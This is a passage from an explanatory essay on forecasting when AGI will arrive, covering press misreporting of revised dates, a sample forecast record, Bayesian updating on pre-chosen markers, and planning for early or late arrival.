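The press made a similar mistake in January 2026. Qubit's Hungarian article *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), whose headline says the end of the world must be postponed, reported that AI would be able to develop itself in the early 2030s *at the earliest*, which turned a central estimate into a lower limit. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relayed the *Guardian*'s story to Romanian readers, mentioned that 2027 had been the "most likely" date and that other members of the team expected later ones, but its headline still said the end was coming later.

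Both articles gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. That figure probably came from the team's website, which at the time showed results based on Lifland's assumptions by default. AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had presented those results as Kokotajlo's view, and it changed the default. The team also contacted the publications, but only one replied, and it denied any error.

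Kokotajlo's actual median had been in a footnote from the first day, but far more people saw the year in the title and the word "postponed". Readers who stopped following the story there would have missed *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which moved the team's dates earlier again, with the comment "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

Marcus also complained that such scenarios work as marketing for AI companies, which raise money more easily if investors think AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues agree that forecasts can affect what they predict. An early date may attract money and talent that speed up development, or alarm regulators into slowing it down. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target manufacturers felt they had to meet. Nobody knows the size or direction of this effect for AGI, so it's a poor reason to publish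 a date the forecaster doesn't believe.

### A completed forecast

Here is a full record from an invented forecaster. Her own view comes from the earlier mixture of fast, middle and slow hypotheses, but she moves half of the slow hypothesis's 20% weight to the possibility that AGI never arrives. People she regards as peers give average probabilities of 11%, 42%, 65% and 77% for AGI within 5, 20, 50 and 100 years, and she gives their average the same weight as her own view.

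| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A single AI system on general sale completes at least 90% of a sealed sample of 500 non-physical work tasks, each at least as well as the median US worker paid to do it in 2025, at no greater cost |
| Conditions | None. The figures include futures with a war, a ban or a pause |
| Date of forecast | 7 October 2026 |
| Own view | 27% by October 2031, 58% by 2046, 75% by 2076, 83% by 2126 |
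| View after deference | 19%, 50%, 70% and 80% by the same dates |
| Never | 10% |
| 10% year and median, after deference | 2029 and 2046 |
| What would change it | If AI can complete three-week software projects by the end of 2027, her own five-year figure rises to 38%. If not, it falls to 18% |
| Next review | January 2028, or as soon as AI completes such projects |

The record gives no end year for the 80% band because her cumulative probability never quite reaches 90%. Leaving the band open is more honest than naming a year in the 2200s.

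She also avoids the words "short" and "long". The policy researcher Helen Toner has pointed out that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant about 10 to 20 years. Many people with "long" timelines now give that same range.

### What five quiet years would do

A forecast changes as time passes, even if the forecaster learns only that AGI hasn't arrived. Ord gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If it hasn't arrived by then, the remaining 80% is rescaled to 100%, and his new median is the year by which he originally gave it a 60% chance of arriving. In the simplest reconstruction of his curve, where the yearly hazard falls after 2038, that year is about 2050.

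| | Early 2026 | Early 2031, if it hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2038 | 2050 |
| Chance by 2046 | 57% | 46% |
| Chance by 2076 | 75% | 69% |
| Chance by 2126 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance within the next five years | 20% | 29% |

Five years without AGI would move Ord's median date back by twelve years. Even if he had not changed his mind, a newspaper could accurately report in 2031 that he had pushed his date back by more than a decade, or that he now thought arrival within five years more likely than before.

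The size of the shift depends on a part of the curve that Ord didn't publish. If the hazard stays high until 2046, which fits his figures equally well, the median moves only to 2041. A forecaster who publishes all four probabilities leaves readers less of the curve to guess.

To see what she has learned, a forecaster should adjust her old forecast for the time that has passed without AGI, then compare it with her new one. Suppose Ord named 2045 in 2031. His old curve, adjusted to 2031, implied 2050, so his forecast would have moved five years earlier, presumably because AI had improved faster than he expected. Without the adjustment, the change would look like a seven-year delay from 2038.

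### Revisions she can see coming

If a forecaster can tell today which way new evidence will move her probability on average, she should move it now. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance by 2031 and is waiting for a report on AI research. She thinks the report is equally likely to raise that to 35% or leave it at 20%. Her probability should already be 27.5%, the average of the two.

This is the basis of Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that people who moved their dates in November 2026 should have done so sooner. He asks, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" He is a little too harsh. Someone who gave the AI companies' claims about their own pace a 60% chance of being accurate had good reason to move her date when outsiders supported those claims. But she should have moved it more than halfway before the report came out.

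The rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, but the median year can drift in a predictable direction even if the forecaster makes no mistake. Ord can say now that there is an 80% chance that by 2031 his median will have moved to a later year, because in the other 20% of cases transformative AI will have arrived.

Median AGI forecasts have moved earlier since about 2020. Sarma and colleagues consider the direction of this shift a fairly robust signal because it appears in surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power, but they put little trust in any specific year. These methods are less independent than they seem, because the survey respondents, forecasters and modellers all saw ChatGPT.

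The shift suggests that forecasters around 2020 gave too little probability to rapid progress, but it doesn't show that the next revision will also be towards earlier dates. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, but his next two moves were later, to 2033 and then 2035. A run of earlier medians also doesn't show that the latest one is right, since forecasters who once underestimated AI can overreact.

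### Choosing markers in advance

A forecaster can get evidence about her hypotheses before AGI arrives by choosing near-term markers, events that are more likely under some hypotheses than others. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's forecast. Its author credits Anthropic with naming a date, but wishes the company had also predicted some earlier steps. He therefore defines the predicted AI precisely enough for the claim to be proved false, then asks what would have to happen along the way for the prediction to be likely.

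Public benchmarks make weak markers. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data. Naam adds that benchmark designers favour tidy tasks because a computer can score them. He prefers company data on real work, but companies choose what to publish. He couldn't make much use of Anthropic's data because the company had released less detail than OpenAI. A marker that relies on such data needs a rule for what happens if the company stops publishing it.

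The forecaster in the template adapts a trigger that Sarma and colleagues suggest, which is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks. She specifies that an outside evaluator must run the test, that the projects must take a skilled person three weeks, and that the AI must complete 80% of them without help by the end of 2027. She gives this a 70% chance if the fast hypothesis is true, 30% if the middle one is, and 10% otherwise, for an overall probability of 42%.

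She then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how each result would change her own view. Her weight on the fast hypothesis would rise from 40% to 67% if the AI passes and fall to 21% if it fails.

| Result | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 27% | 58% | 75% | 83% | 10% |
| AI passes | 38% | 77% | 90% | 95% | 2% |
| AI fails | 18% | 44% | 63% | 73% | 16% |

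The table counts from October 2026 and leaves out the effect of the months before the result. Averaging the last two rows, with weights of 42% and 58%, reproduces the first row. This check is useful because people often decide how far good news would shift their forecast and forget that its absence must shift it the other way.

Writing down the effect beforehand also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Someone expecting early AGI will be tempted to count a narrow failure as a pass. If the AI passes, a sceptic may decide that software was always the easy part. Either objection could be sound, but the forecaster should have considered it when she chose the 70% and the 10%. If something still surprises her, she can record a separate change and the reason for it.

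### Making plans with a wide band

Ord warns officials against picking whichever date in a wide band is most convenient, or waiting for the uncertainty to clear. The first mistake is like a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. The second is a mistake because the uncertainty probably won't clear until it is too late for anything but a crude response.

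Toby Ord recommends a portfolio of work that covers both early and late arrival of AGI. He thinks governments and universities should do more to prepare for an early arrival, when the world will be least ready. He thinks people who already work on AI risk have mostly prepared for that case and may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close. It came out in 2020, and many people now tell him that it led them to work on such risks.

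Ord estimates that a new book would need about five years to have an effect. With a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, the project keeps 80% of its expected value. This slightly overstates its value, because a book that takes effect one year before transformative AI has little time to change anything. On his curve, the book has a 57% chance of at least five years of influence. A project with a large enough benefit could still be worth that risk.

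Long projects should also depend less on present circumstances. By 2035, different companies may lead AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. A campaign built around today's chief executives could be useless by then.

The commenter who gave full automation of AI research an even chance within five years replied that most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. The commenter added that early arrival is more dangerous, so work on it may do more good, and that much of this work would remain useful if AI came later.

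Part of this disagreement follows from the probabilities each side uses. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. At Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, the first project is the better choice only if it does more than four times as much good when it succeeds as the second does. At the commenter's 50%, it has to do only slightly more. If the first project would instead do half as much good as the second when AI arrives late, Ord's threshold falls from four times to two. The two sides could get further by estimating how useful early work would be if AI arrives late than by arguing about the median. One reader doubted that such work carries over safely at all, since AI companies also cite early arrival as their reason for racing ahead.

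Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, and equally bad if it fails if superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of that year. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to prepare for early AGI without first agreeing on its probability, as military planners do for an attack on Taiwan.

A government can start now on measures that make sense whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. The value of other measures depends on when AGI arrives. The case for imposing strict safety rules immediately rests on AGI being close. If it isn't, the rules may burden small companies and block useful research, and these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that never happened. For measures like these, Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers in advance.

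The right trigger for action depends on the harm. Security measures should be based on what AI systems can do in tests before release. Help for displaced workers can start after employment and wages change, but the system for delivering it needs to be built earlier, because expanding unemployment insurance takes years of legislation.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest that planners drop their assumptions of late AGI if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research. This trigger is hard to use because the companies hold the data, and because more automation may only keep progress at its present pace as research gets harder. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, there may also be little time between a trigger and AGI, so a government that wants to respond then needs to have already drafted the rules and set aside the money.
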